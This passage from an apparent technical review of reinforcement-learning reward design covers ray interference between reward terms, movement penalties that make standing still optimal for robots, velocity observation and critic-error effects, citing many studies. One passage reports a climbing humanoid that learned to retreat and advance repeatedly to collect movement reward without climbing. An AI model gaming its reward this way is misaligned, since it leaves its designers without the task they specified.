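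Often the training record is too limited to identify any cause. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) describes one PPO run in which the reward became about a hundred times worse after episode 95 and began to recover markedly after episode 210. The final reward was −22,079, about 2.5 times as negative as in the best training episode. The paper says the cause may have been an excessive policy update, an unstable critic or interference from a layer that corrects infeasible actions, but that the saved data cannot distinguish between them. It recommends at least five training runs with different seeds.

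The learning rate alone can determine whether a collapse occurs. In the simulated auction in *Zero Collapse* (2026), the reward changes abruptly at certain bids. At a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. At $10^{-7}$, they collapsed much earlier. At $10^{-9}$, none collapsed within 500 epochs, but the policies may have learned too slowly to reach the region where collapse occurs. The reward was the same in every case, so the weights cannot explain the difference.

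Similar declines occur in language model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a failure in which training is stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapses. It attributes the collapse to a learning rate that stays at its peak while the randomness of the model's output falls, and the remedy is to lower the learning rate over time.

*C3* (2026) comes closer to testing the reward itself. A shopping agent trained by PPO with an added reward for intermediate steps fell from 69.0% to 11.2% success late in training, as its final reasoning became long and repetitive. The researchers changed how the algorithm assigned credit to individual parts of the agent's output but kept the same reward. With this change, success fell only from 66.2% to 60.8% over the same period.

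## Why learning can stall on one reward before it starts on the next

An agent that trains on several rewards at once sometimes learns them one after another, with a long stall in between. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced this pattern to a combination of two causes: the rewards conflict, and the agent learns slowly about any reward it rarely earns. Either cause alone does little harm. They named the combination ray interference.

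### The smallest model

Their smallest model has two contexts, or situations, and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns 1 in context 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. Each episode lasts one step. The components $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of choosing the right action in contexts 1 and 2, and the agent maximises their sum.

The policy has three parameters. The first, $\theta_1$, affects only context 1, and $\theta_2$ affects only context 2. The third is a shared bias, $\theta_3$, which makes action 1 more likely in both contexts. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$,

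$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3).$$

Raising the bias therefore helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. The gradients are

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1).$$

Their directions never change, and the cosine between them is −1/2 at every setting of the parameters. Writing $f_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$, gradient ascent on the sum gives

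$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2f_1^2 - f_1 f_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2f_2^2 - f_1 f_2.$$

The squared part is the progress a component makes from its own gradient. The product $f_1 f_2$ is the progress it loses because the other component pulls the shared bias the opposite way.

Learning stops at four points, the corners where each success rate is 0 or 1. The corner (0, 0) is unstable, so a policy near it moves away, and (1, 1) is the stable optimum. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are saddle points, which attract the policy from some directions and repel it in others. A policy that comes close to a saddle point eventually leaves, but this can take a very long time.

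### Winner-take-all regions

Context 1 gets worse whenever $2f_1 < f_2$. At low success rates, $f_k$ is almost equal to $J_k$, so this happens once $J_2$ is more than about twice $J_1$. Schaul and colleagues use the term "winner-take-all" for a region where only one component improves. If the starting points lie close to (0, 0) and are spread evenly over all directions, 59% of them fall in such a region.

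The equations give these rates at five combinations of success rates:

| $J_1$ | $J_2$ | Rate of change of $J_1$ | Rate of change of $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.005 | +0.078 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | +0.123 | −0.002 |

A modest lead in context 2 is enough to make performance in context 1 worse. When context 2 is almost solved, performance in both contexts barely changes and the reward curve looks flat. Learning speeds up again only after context 1 has recovered.

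Changing the reward weights moves the boundaries of these regions. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two components, context 1 gets worse near the origin when $J_2$ exceeds $2(w_1/w_2)J_1$. At equal weights, each component falls in about 30% of starting directions. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the heavier component falls in 8% of them and the lighter one in 70%. The winner-take-all regions then cover 78% of directions instead of 59%, so unequal weights make one-sided learning more likely but also make it easier to predict which component will fall.

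### Why the second reward starts slowly

The factor $J(1-J)$ in each gradient is small when $J$ is near 0 or 1. Near $J = 1$, there is little left to improve. Near $J = 0$, the gradient is small because the agent's own behaviour produces its training data and, in this model, it learns only from rewarded choices. At a success rate of 0.01, it makes the right choice once in a hundred tries on average.

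Once context 2 is solved, $J_1$ grows at the rate $2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$, so a success rate ten times lower makes learning about a hundred times slower. Reaching 50% success takes 6.6 units of time if $J_1$ starts at 0.1, 54 units if it starts at 0.01 and 506 units if it starts at 0.001. The first stage of learning lengthens this wait by pushing $J_1$ down. Doubling the weight on context 1 at this point would halve the wait.

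In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right action for each context, so learning does not depend on the agent's own choices. The gradient's size is then proportional to $1-J$, which is largest when performance is worst. The cosine is still −1/2, but $J_1$ changes at the rate $J_1(1-J_1)(1-2J_1+J_2)$. This rate is always positive for the weaker context, so performance can fall only in the stronger one, and the model has no plateau.

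### Tests of the model

Schaul and colleagues ran many simulations from a low start, with an average success rate of 10% per context, and recorded the slowest progress in each run, excluding the beginning and the end. In about 20% of the runs that trained on the policy's own actions, the total across contexts improved at a rate of $10^{-5}$ or less at some point, compared with a peak rate of 0.125 when both contexts improve together. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, success in the weaker context has dropped to about 0.2%. About half of the starts at 10% success led to a plateau with a rate of $10^{-4}$ or less, and a rate of $10^{-4}$ already makes training roughly ten times longer than on the balanced path.

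Removing either cause eliminated these plateaus. Using separate networks, or a table with its own entries for every context, removed the interference. Collecting data with uniformly random actions, or using supervised training, removed the link between performance and learning. Unequal starting performance made a flat plateau more likely, while deeper or wider networks made no qualitative difference.

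With eight contexts and eight actions, the agent typically learned about three components before the first plateau. It then learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that interference lowers performance on the last components during every earlier stage, so learning on them starts from an extremely low level. The other is that a parameter change that helps a new component lasts only if it leaves the components already learned intact, because learning on those components otherwise reverses it.

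### From contexts to reward terms

The model differs from a robot's reward in ways that determine whether the same stall can occur. In the model, both contexts can reach a success rate of 1 together, so performance can always improve beyond the plateau. When reward terms truly trade off against each other, a flat curve may instead mean that the policy has already reached the best compromise.

The two contexts also supply separate data, whereas a robot receives a value for every reward term at every step. An arm that never reaches its target still collects plenty of information about its speed and energy use. Whether low performance on a term means slow learning therefore depends on the term's shape.

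Schaul and colleagues generalise their model to any components whose gradients have the form $f_k(J_k)\,v_k$, where $f_k$ sets how strongly the component learns at its current performance and $v_k$ gives the direction. A saddle point exists if at least one component has $f_k(0) = 0$, meaning that it learns nothing at its lowest performance, and the others stop learning at their best. A bonus for being close to a target nearly meets the first condition, because it is almost flat far from the target. A penalty on squared joint speed does not, because it is steepest when the joints move fastest, and neither does a reward that falls in proportion to the distance from the target, because its slope is the same everywhere.

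*BlinkMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid controller with a reward term of this last kind, $\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$, where $e$ is the tracking error and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. The term's slope is 30% of its maximum when the error is large enough to reduce the term to 0.08, and only 3.5% when the term falls to 0.007. The slope is also zero at zero error, so learning on this term is slow at both ends of its range, much as it is with $J(1-J)$.

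*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared quadratic and bell-shaped target rewards in a model with a real-valued action. One reward term penalised effort, which favoured actions near zero, and the other rewarded actions near a target. When both terms were quadratic, as in Illustration 2, the time needed to reach the compromise grew only with the logarithm of the starting distance. A narrow bell-shaped target reward made learning exponentially slow, even without the effort penalty. According to the paper's formulas, starting five target widths away instead of three multiplies the time needed to get within a tenth of a width by about 700 with the bell-shaped reward, but adds only 15% with the quadratic one.

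In robot control, ray interference therefore most likely means that the policy improves first on a penalty that gives a useful signal everywhere, while it stalls on a task term that is nearly flat at low performance. In the two-context model, the policy always escapes the saddle point eventually. On a robot, however, a penalty can make standing still a true local optimum, which is worse than a plateau because the robot never leaves it.

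### Evidence from larger systems

*Ray Interference* suggested that the plateaus seen in Atari games might come from interference between skills. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* by giving the later part of a game its own network. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent stalled at 6,600 points. A copy that started each episode where the original had stalled, and updated its own parameters, reached up to 14,500. Across all the Atari games, such copies raised scores by a median of 25%. Doubling the training time gained only 3.3%, and doubling both the training time and the network's size gained 7.4%.

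This is good evidence that one part of a game can hold back another, but less direct evidence for ray interference. The copy trained only on the later part of the game, so it had more concentrated experience as well as separate parameters. The agents also learned from stored experience, which weakens the link between current performance and training data. The original agent's memory contained experience from beyond the plateau, but the agent still failed to progress.

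Language models are a closer test because they usually train on their own recent answers. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one hard mathematics problem together with one easy problem. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy one but learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. A closely related easy problem slowed learning on the hard one far less. Their training method compares several answers to the same problem, so if every answer fails, that problem contributes nothing to the update. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which accuracy rises on some problems while the model assigns lower probability to correct solutions to others.

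*GDPO* (2026) studies several rewards for the same answer, which is closer to a robot's situation than separate problems, which are contexts rather than reward terms. When one reward was much easier to earn than the others, the model often learned mainly that one, however the rewards were weighted. This fits the prediction that early success on a reward leads to more learning on it, but an easy reward may simply have a larger gradient, without any conflict between the rewards.

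The closest case in robot control is *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (An, De Vincenti and colleagues, 2025), which used PPO to train four-legged robots with arms to pick up a box, carry it and put it down. Lowering the box required the opposite of the lifting motion the robots had already learned, so they had become unlikely to try it. Once they learned to lower the box, they tended to forget how to lift it. Lifting and lowering happen at different moments and can both succeed in one episode, so they are closer to the model's two contexts than a task term and an energy penalty are.

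In a simpler test, an arm had to touch four points in order. A comparison method that kept giving the full reward for completed stages stalled at the third stage for about 3,000 training iterations. An and colleagues attribute the stall to the size of the earlier rewards, which they say masked the small initial reward for the fourth stage. That explanation does not require the gradients to conflict, so the stall confirms that robots can learn rewards in sequence without showing that ray interference was the cause.

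Other work in continuous control suggests that interference is often manageable. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) used SAC to train one agent on 10 or 50 robot-arm tasks. Widening an ordinary network worked at least as well as using special designs for sharing knowledge between tasks, and a larger critic helped more than a larger policy. In the two-context model, by contrast, network size made little difference. However, every update used equal amounts of stored data from each task, so the agent kept training on the tasks it did badly. The researchers compared performance and did not look for plateaus between tasks.

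### Plateaus with other causes

Learning can plateau even with only one reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a single-state problem in which a badly initialised policy spent about eight million iterations near a poor choice. The coupling between performance and learning was enough to cause the delay.

Learning can also stall because policy updates are too large. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to control 512 different simulated bodies. When learning plateaued, the gradients and policy updates stayed large, whereas gradients shrink near a saddle point. The policy was bouncing around a local optimum because each update was too large for the amount of data behind it. When they restarted a stalled run with a tighter limit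 on how far the policy could change, it began improving again immediately.

Learning in stages does not prove interference either. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that an agent in a grid world improved in sudden steps as its policy became more complex, and their theory explains the steps without conflicting rewards. Supervision removed the plateaus from the two-context model, but deep networks can still plateau during supervised training, as *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes.

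### Reducing the stall

Schaul and colleagues' analysis points to two approaches, though they did not test a complete remedy on a robot. The first is to reduce interference, either by giving each component its own network and later training a single network to imitate them all, or by removing the conflicting part of the gradients. Separate policies are not always necessary. In An and colleagues' single-robot task, a single policy whose reward weights adapted to its current stage succeeded in 93.6% of trials, compared with 91.2% for a method with a separate policy for each stage. A single policy trained by the comparison method that had stalled in the arm test never succeeded.

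The second approach is to keep the neglected reward from becoming too rare or too flat. Stored or exploratory data help, because the agent then sees successful actions that its current policy would seldom choose. For tracking tasks, the designer can start with a wide tolerance and gradually narrow it, as *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) does with a humanoid's tracking rewards, so that the robot learns rough movements before precise ones. Qu and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by giving their language model the opening of a human solution to each hard problem. The skills it learned this way carried over to the same problems without the opening.

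Another option is to withhold the easy reward until the hard one is high enough. In *GDPO*, this worked better than only increasing the weight on the hard reward. It could make learning harder for a robot that almost never completes its task, because the easy reward would then provide no guidance.

Choosing what to practise can also help, but Schaul and colleagues warn that a training schedule based on recent progress may strengthen winner-take-all learning. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) tests a schedule that favours starting situations with middling success rates. For robot-arm tasks, its score is essentially $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it peaks where the two-context model learns fastest. Every situation keeps some chance of selection, so the hardest ones stay in training. On a task of screwing a nut onto a bolt, this schedule reached 70% success, compared with 6%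 for uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues' warning may matter less here because skills learned in one starting position probably help in others. Reward terms cannot be selected this way, since every movement of the robot affects all of them at once.

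## How a penalty can stop a robot from discovering the task

An unskilled robot receives the same penalty for moving as a skilled one, but only the skilled robot regularly earns the task reward that makes moving worthwhile. Suppose that success gives a reward of 10, moving incurs a penalty of 0.5 per episode, and early random movement succeeds 2% of the time. Moving then earns 0.02 × 10 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while standing still earns 0. A policy that always succeeds would earn 9.5, but the robot has not yet found one, and so far it has earned more on average by standing still.

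If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pays $R$ on success and costs $c$ either way, it beats standing still only when

$$pR - c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{R}.$$

The break-even success rate here is 0.5/10, or 5%. It rises in proportion to the weight on the penalty:

| Cost of moving | Break-even success rate | Average return from trying at 2% success | Return of a skilled policy |
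|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | +0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 5% | −0.3 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10% | −0.8 | 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 25% | −2.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100% | −9.8 | 0 |

A beginner therefore loses reward on average by trying the task when the penalty is above 0.2, and even a perfect policy does when it is above 10. Between these limits, the skilled policy is still the best one, but training on the beginner's attempts tends to steer it away from that policy. The upper limit is 50 times the lower one, a ratio equal to one divided by the beginner's success rate, so the range of misleading penalties is widest for the hardest tasks.

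Success rates far below 2% are realistic when the reward comes only at the target. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a random policy had a 0.006% chance of moving a robot arm's hand to a 1 cm target and needed about two million steps on average to receive its first reward. At that rate, a movement penalty above 0.0006 per attempt would, on average, outweigh a success bonus of 10.

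### A race between learning and giving up

A robot that starts below the break-even success rate can still learn the task, because it can improve while it is still trying. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy attempts the task, so the expected return is $J = x(10p - c)$. The slope with respect to $x$ is $10p - c$, which is negative below break-even, so training makes attempts rarer. The slope with respect to $p$ is $10x$, so the success rate improves more slowly as attempts become rarer.

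The outcome depends on which change happens faster. Suppose the probability of trying and the probability of succeeding are each a logistic function of their own parameter, and the policy follows the exact gradient, starting by trying half the time and succeeding in 2% of attempts. With a penalty of 0.5, the probability of trying falls from 50% to 42% before skill reaches break-even, and then recovers. With a penalty of 1 it falls to 15%, and with a penalty of 2.5 it falls to 0.014%, or about one attempt in 7,000 episodes. Lower initial skill has a similar effect. With a penalty of 0.5 and a starting success rate of 0.5%, the probability of trying falls to 0.3%.

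In this model the policy always recovers eventually, because its probability of attempting the task never reaches zero. But a real algorithm learns from samples, and a batch without attempts contains no information about how to succeed. Standing still can also be a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy makes it worse. If an arm must move 30 cm to earn any reward, then moving it 1 cm or even 20 cm only incurs the energy penalty.

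A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* generalizes the skilled policy's limit. If the reward for reaching the final state is $\alpha$, and a policy that meets all the constraints has a total movement penalty of at most $\tau$ before weighting, the weight on movement must be smaller than $\alpha/\tau$. Together with the theorem's other conditions, this guarantees that the best policy for the reward also solves the original problem, but not that an untrained robot will find that policy.

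This limit helps explain why a movement penalty ten times the recommended value led to more failures in the paper's experiment. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks for a reward of 10, and each move carried a penalty of 0.12 at the recommended weight. An episode allowed at most 75 moves, so the total penalty could not exceed 9. At ten times that weight, the penalty exceeded the reward for any success that took more than eight moves. The agents had already learned to reach the landmarks in earlier training without a movement penalty, so the larger penalty discouraged a skill they already had rather than preventing them from discovering it.

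### Speed penalties on seven simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of one penalty across different machines. They used PPO to train policies for seven Isaac Lab tasks with the reward $r_0 - \beta e_v$ introduced earlier, where $r_0$ scores position and $e_v$ is a squared speed. For each task, they trained policies with five random seeds at each penalty weight $\beta$. The policies had full information about positions and velocities.

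They then tested each policy for 600 control steps without exploration noise, from a fixed set of 128 starting states or targets (640 for the humanoid). A trial counted as a success if the robot ever met limits on both position error and speed. A pendulum, for instance, had to be within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright and turning at less than 0.5 radians per second. The dwell time is the longest unbroken period for which the robot met all the limits, averaged over trials. With no speed penalty at all, the results were:

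| Task at $\beta = 0$ | Success rate | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum with a motor at the elbow) | 1.00 | 8.13 s |
| Pendubot (two-link pendulum with a motor at the shoulder) | 0.973 | 7.00 s |
| Cartpole (pole on a cart) | 1.00 | 7.81 s |
| Double cart pendulum (two linked poles on a cart) | 1.00 | 8.88 s |
| Quadcopter | 0.894 | 10.09 s |
| Franka (seven-joint arm) | 0.870 | 14.86 s |
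| Humanoid | 0.997 | 6.74 s |

Without a reward for being slow, every robot still learned to approach its target, brake and stay there. Small penalties did little harm, but large ones ruined performance. At the largest weight, success and dwell time both fell to zero for the Acrobot and the double cart pendulum. The Franka arm's dwell time fell from 14.86 to 1.46 seconds and the humanoid's from 6.74 to 0.089 seconds.

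For the quadcopter and humanoid, the training curves showed little sign of failure, as returns stayed within a fairly narrow range across the sweep even where success collapsed. Similar returns need not mean similar behaviour, because a policy can make up for poor progress towards the target by moving less, and the return is calculated differently for each value of $\beta$.

This sweep does not separate a robot that never discovers the task from one for which the task no longer pays. A rough calculation for the cartpole shows how soon the task can stop paying. Suppose a swing-up takes 100 steps, the squared speeds average 10 during it, and the position term stays at −5 until the end, when it rises to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the swing-up is worthwhile only if

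$$\beta < \frac{6\,\gamma^{100}}{10\,(1-\gamma^{100})} \approx 0.35.$$

Above that weight, leaving the pole hanging is the better policy even for an expert. For a beginner whose swing-ups succeed 2% of the time, the limit is about 0.007. The most extreme failures in the sweep may therefore have occurred because the penalty changed the optimal policy, in which case more exploration would not fix them. Large speed penalties also produced much larger critic errors, which can also make training fail.

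### Why the reward can leave out speed

Speed penalties came to robot learning from classical control, where they can serve a numerical purpose. A trajectory optimiser plans a whole movement, and many optimisers use the curvature of the objective to choose their next step. Without a speed term, the objective can be flat in some directions, which makes the calculation unstable. When Zhang and colleagues planned movements this way, a moderate speed penalty raised the Acrobot's average dwell time from 1.41 seconds to between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds. The Pendubot's dwell time rose from almost nothing without the penalty to 3.8 seconds at a weight near 2. A very large weight again prevented success for both robots.

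PPO does not use that curvature. It judges an action by the positions that follow, so it can learn to brake from positions alone.

In a small example from the paper, a point at position $q$ with velocity $v$ moves to $q + v$ in one step, the action $a$ changes its velocity to $v + a$, and the reward is $-q^2$. An action first affects the position two steps later, when it is $q + 2v + a$, so the best action is $a = -q - 2v$. The $-2v$ term brakes the point, even though the reward depends only on position. If the point starts at $q = -2$ with $v = 1$, the best action is 0 and the point coasts to −1. The next action is −1, and the point comes to rest at the target, $q = 0$.

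### Why the policy must still observe speed

If the same point starts at $q = -2$ with $v = 3$, the best action is −4 instead of 0. A policy that receives only the position must choose the same action in both cases. If the two speeds are equally likely, its best choice is −2, which leaves the slow point two units short of the target after two steps and the fast one two units beyond it. The reward still ranks the movements correctly, but the policy lacks the information to choose the best one.

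Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A smooth, memoryless policy that sees only positions cannot make a mechanical system settle at its target if nothing else slows the system down. For the system to settle, a cloud of nearby starting states, each with a position and a momentum, must shrink towards a single point. Forces that depend only on position can stretch or bend this cloud but cannot change its volume.

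The researchers then removed velocity from the policy's observations and kept the reward at $\beta = 0$. The Pendubot's success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.009, and the quadcopter never succeeded. The double cart pendulum still reached an upright, slow state in 99.5% of trials, but its average dwell time fell from 8.88 to 0.017 seconds, so it swung through the target without stopping. The cartpole succeeded in 75.5% of trials, but its dwell time fell from 7.81 to 0.63 seconds.

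Dwell time fell much less for the arm (from 14.86 to 11.54 seconds) and the humanoid (from 6.74 to 5.28 seconds). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to damping from outside the policy, since the arm has a low-level controller that holds its joints in position and the humanoid loses energy through contact with the ground. On a real robot, some part of the system must respond to velocity, but it doesn't have to be the learned policy.

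### When the target leaves a joint free to move

With a position-only reward, the robot learns to brake only the movements that change the reward. The Franka arm has seven joints, but the hand's position and orientation fix only six quantities, so the joints can keep drifting while the hand stays still.

Zhang and colleagues compared two targets for this arm. The full target specified a posture for all seven joints, and the partial target specified only the hand's position and orientation. Without a speed penalty, the arm met the joint-speed limit in 75.9% of time steps with the full target, compared with 8.8% with the partial target.

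With the partial target, a speed penalty of 0.001 raised the dwell time to 15.13 seconds, about the same as the full target achieved without a penalty. Performance with both targets eventually declined as $\beta$ grew, so the penalty was not a substitute for a complete target.

This joint motion happens within a single episode, under a fixed policy, so it is not drift over training. A designer who sees an elbow moving in a recording can distinguish this motion from drift only by comparing policies from different stages of training.

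An unrewarded joint can also move to its limit and stay there. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyses a humanoid trained in stages, this happens when the rest of the reward keeps improving as the joint moves in one direction. The paper recommends including every powered joint in the reward, with either a target or a mild penalty, and adding a barrier near its limits.

### Standing still in legged robots

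Several recent locomotion projects changed their rewards because robots stood still or stopped short of an obstacle. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), the reward favoured smooth actions and little turning. A robot could score well on both by standing still, which the paper describes as a local optimum. The researchers set the weight on the turning term to 0.2 for the first 200,000 training steps so that the robots would learn to walk, then raised it to 0.4 so that they would walk straight.

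A robot may also stop because it loses more reward by falling than by waiting. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to follow speed commands over stepping stones and narrow beams. Policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of these obstacles, and they never crossed with only the usual reward for matching the commanded speed.

The weights in that reward show why halting was attractive. A robot told to walk straight ahead could earn up to 2.0 per step for matching the commanded forward speed, 2.0 for matching the commanded turning rate and 1.1 for staying upright. A halted robot still earned the last two, so it kept at least 3.1 of the possible 5.1. If a fall forfeits all later reward, crossing is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 61% of the time (3.1/5.1). This rough estimate ignores the other penalties, but it shows that the break-even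 rate can be far above 5% when standing still is rewarded.

Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. By the same calculation, this lowers the break-even rate to 3.1/6.6, or 47%. It also lets the robot slow down at an obstacle without losing the bonus, whereas the original term was highest when the robot matched the commanded speed exactly.

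In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of a penalty. They trained a humanoid to climb onto platforms up to 0.85 m high, with a penalty that rose steeply when contact forces exceeded a safe level. When the task term penalised distance from the goal, the robot failed to combine success with safe contact. When they kept this task term but greatly reduced the penalties, the robot reached the goal, so the penalties had been blocking the task. However, it got there by jumping with its whole body, with impacts and joint torques too large for real hardware.

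They solved the problem by changing the task term instead. At every step, the robot received a reward of -1 unless it got further than its best point so far in the episode. Standing still was penalized as much as any other lack of progress. Fast progress brought no more reward per step than slow progress, so the robot had less reason to rush into hard contacts. With the full penalties in place, the climbing policy succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 simulated trials.

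Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for moving towards the goal and penalising it for low speed, but this was not enough to make it climb the platform. The robot learned to retreat abruptly from the platform and then advance slowly, over and over, which earned reward for movement without having to climb.

Discounting can make waiting even more attractive. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its task reward only at the end of an episode but was penalized throughout, more heavily when it walked. The researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target to offset the discounting of the late reward.

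Designers can also reduce the problem by penalising unwanted movement more heavily than movement the task requires. In *S2M-Trek* (2026), a wheel-legged robot carries loose balls on a plate. Its reward has a light penalty on the balls' horizontal speed, because the robot has to move to carry them, and a heavier penalty on their vertical speed, which is a sign of bouncing. One reason the paper gives for this choice is to keep the robot from freezing.

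### When a penalty is redundant, useful or harmful

A speed penalty is redundant when the position reward covers every joint that matters, gives a useful signal along the way, and the policy can observe velocity. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for simulated robots that must reach a target and stay there. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that velocity penalties brought no significant benefit when the reward guided the arm throughout its movement. A very small acceleration penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, reduced average acceleration by up to 12% without a clear effect on final performance, but it slowed early learning.

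A penalty is useful when it adds a requirement that the task term leaves out. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained only for forward speed tilted by more than 30°, and its estimated probability of exceeding its orientation limits was 0.85. A fixed penalty significantly reduced both the tilt and this probability.

Kordos and colleagues found that an energy penalty made their four-legged robot do worse on simulated terrain but better on a real course with two steps and a downward ramp. On the real course, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in four of five trials, while the policy trained without it failed all five. The penalised trot, which always kept at least one foot on the ground, was probably less sensitive to timing errors. Adding 20 milliseconds of delay in simulation raised its speed-tracking error from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s, but raised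 the unpenalised gait's error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s.

A useful penalty must also be large enough to change behaviour. *ECO* (2026) observes that designers of walking robots often keep energy penalties mild to avoid disturbing the main task, and that these penalties then barely reduce excessive torque. In the landmark task, a movement penalty one tenth of the recommended value also did not reduce the number of moves.

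A penalty is harmful when it discourages movement that the robot needs before it can earn enough task reward to offset the penalty. If the weight is high enough to make standing still the better choice for a beginner but not for a skilled policy, the harm comes mainly from timing, and the designer can add the penalty later in training. Freitag and colleagues found that this works best when the robot can learn the task but the penalties discourage the exploration it needs. If the weight is so high that standing still is better even than a skilled policy, the robot will move only if the designer lowers the weight or changes the reward.

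## How value estimates and normalisation shift the balance between rewards

A reward term's effective weight can differ from its written weight because the critic estimates one term's future rewards less accurately than another's, or because normalisation rescales the rewards or advantages before the update.

### How critic errors act as weights

SAC and TD3 move the policy towards actions with a higher critic estimate. Suppose the reward has one incentive and one penalty, each with a weight of 1, and the critic captures all of the difference in future penalties between two actions but only half of the difference in future incentives. The policy then learns as if the weights were 0.5 for the incentive and 1 for the penalty. An error that is the same for every action in a state does no harm, because it doesn't change which action has the higher estimate.

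In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) argue that such uneven errors are a particular danger with mixed-sign rewards, which contain separate positive and negative terms. SAC and TD3 use the lower of two critics' estimates to keep overestimates from feeding back into the critics' targets, but this correction is unlikely to cancel the upward bias exactly. The remaining error can affect one term more than the other.

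The correction itself could favour caution. If two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower of their estimates is on average $0.56\sigma$ too low. Suppose that driving towards a goal is truly worth 2, but $\sigma$ is 3 because the critics have seen few goals. Standing still is truly worth 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The lower estimates then average 0.31 for driving and 0.72 for standing still, so standing still looks better even though it is worth less.

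Early experience can shift the balance further. Agents that train on stored data tend to overemphasise what they collected first. With a mixed reward, this favours the terms that an unskilled agent can already affect. For example, such an agent can avoid obstacles by hardly moving, well before it can reach many goals.

### Incentives and costs in Safety Gym

Markowitz and colleagues tested SAC and TD3 on Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks. Depending on the task, the robot has 1,000 steps to reach as many goals, press as many buttons or push a box to as many positions as it can. Each contact with an obstacle incurs a fixed penalty. The Point and Car robots have two control inputs each, and the four-legged Doggo has twelve. The researchers trained each algorithm five times on each of 24 configurations, which combined different robots, tasks, obstacles and penalties, including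 a penalty of zero.

SAC and TD3 generally failed to reach adequate performance, and they did worse as the penalty grew. They collected incentives well only when the costs had almost no weight. The researchers' own algorithm, OPAC², collected far more incentives. It also incurred more costs, but by a much smaller factor, so its total reward was higher. The failures of SAC and TD3 therefore look like excessive caution.

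To see when the imbalance began, the researchers measured the ratio of the change in each agent's costs to the change in its incentives after 200,000 steps. SAC and TD3 came close to OPAC² only in configurations where this early ratio was similar to that of OPAC². This is a correlation across configurations, but it fits the idea that an early emphasis on costs persists.

The SAC and TD3 critics also underestimated the true value in every Point and Car environment, while for Doggo the direction of the error varied. A single critic estimated the total reward in these runs, so the measurements do not show how much of the error came from incentives and how much from costs. The claim that errors affected them unequally is based on the agents' behaviour.

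One remedy was to reset the networks every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored experience. The new critic learned from all of that experience without starting from the old critic's errors. Resetting reduced the critic's errors on data held out from training, and in many cases SAC and TD3 learned tasks they could not learn otherwise, though they still often fell short of OPAC². Resetting also makes the robot act with an untrained policy again, which is a problem when every collision during training matters.

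OPAC² applies the ordinary policy-gradient update to stored states, with $Q - V$ as the advantage, instead of maximising the critic. Subtracting $V$ removes any error that the two estimates share, and the weaker feedback between policy and critic makes overestimates less likely to grow. OPAC² had much smaller critic errors, and resetting usually made it worse.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of this change, because OPAC² also standardises its advantages and uses a different bonus for randomness. In further experiments with a limit on costs, every algorithm had separate critics for reward and cost and met the limit, but OPAC² still earned the most reward. On ten control tasks without mixed-sign rewards, OPAC² did worse overall than SAC, so its lead was specific to rewards with competing terms.

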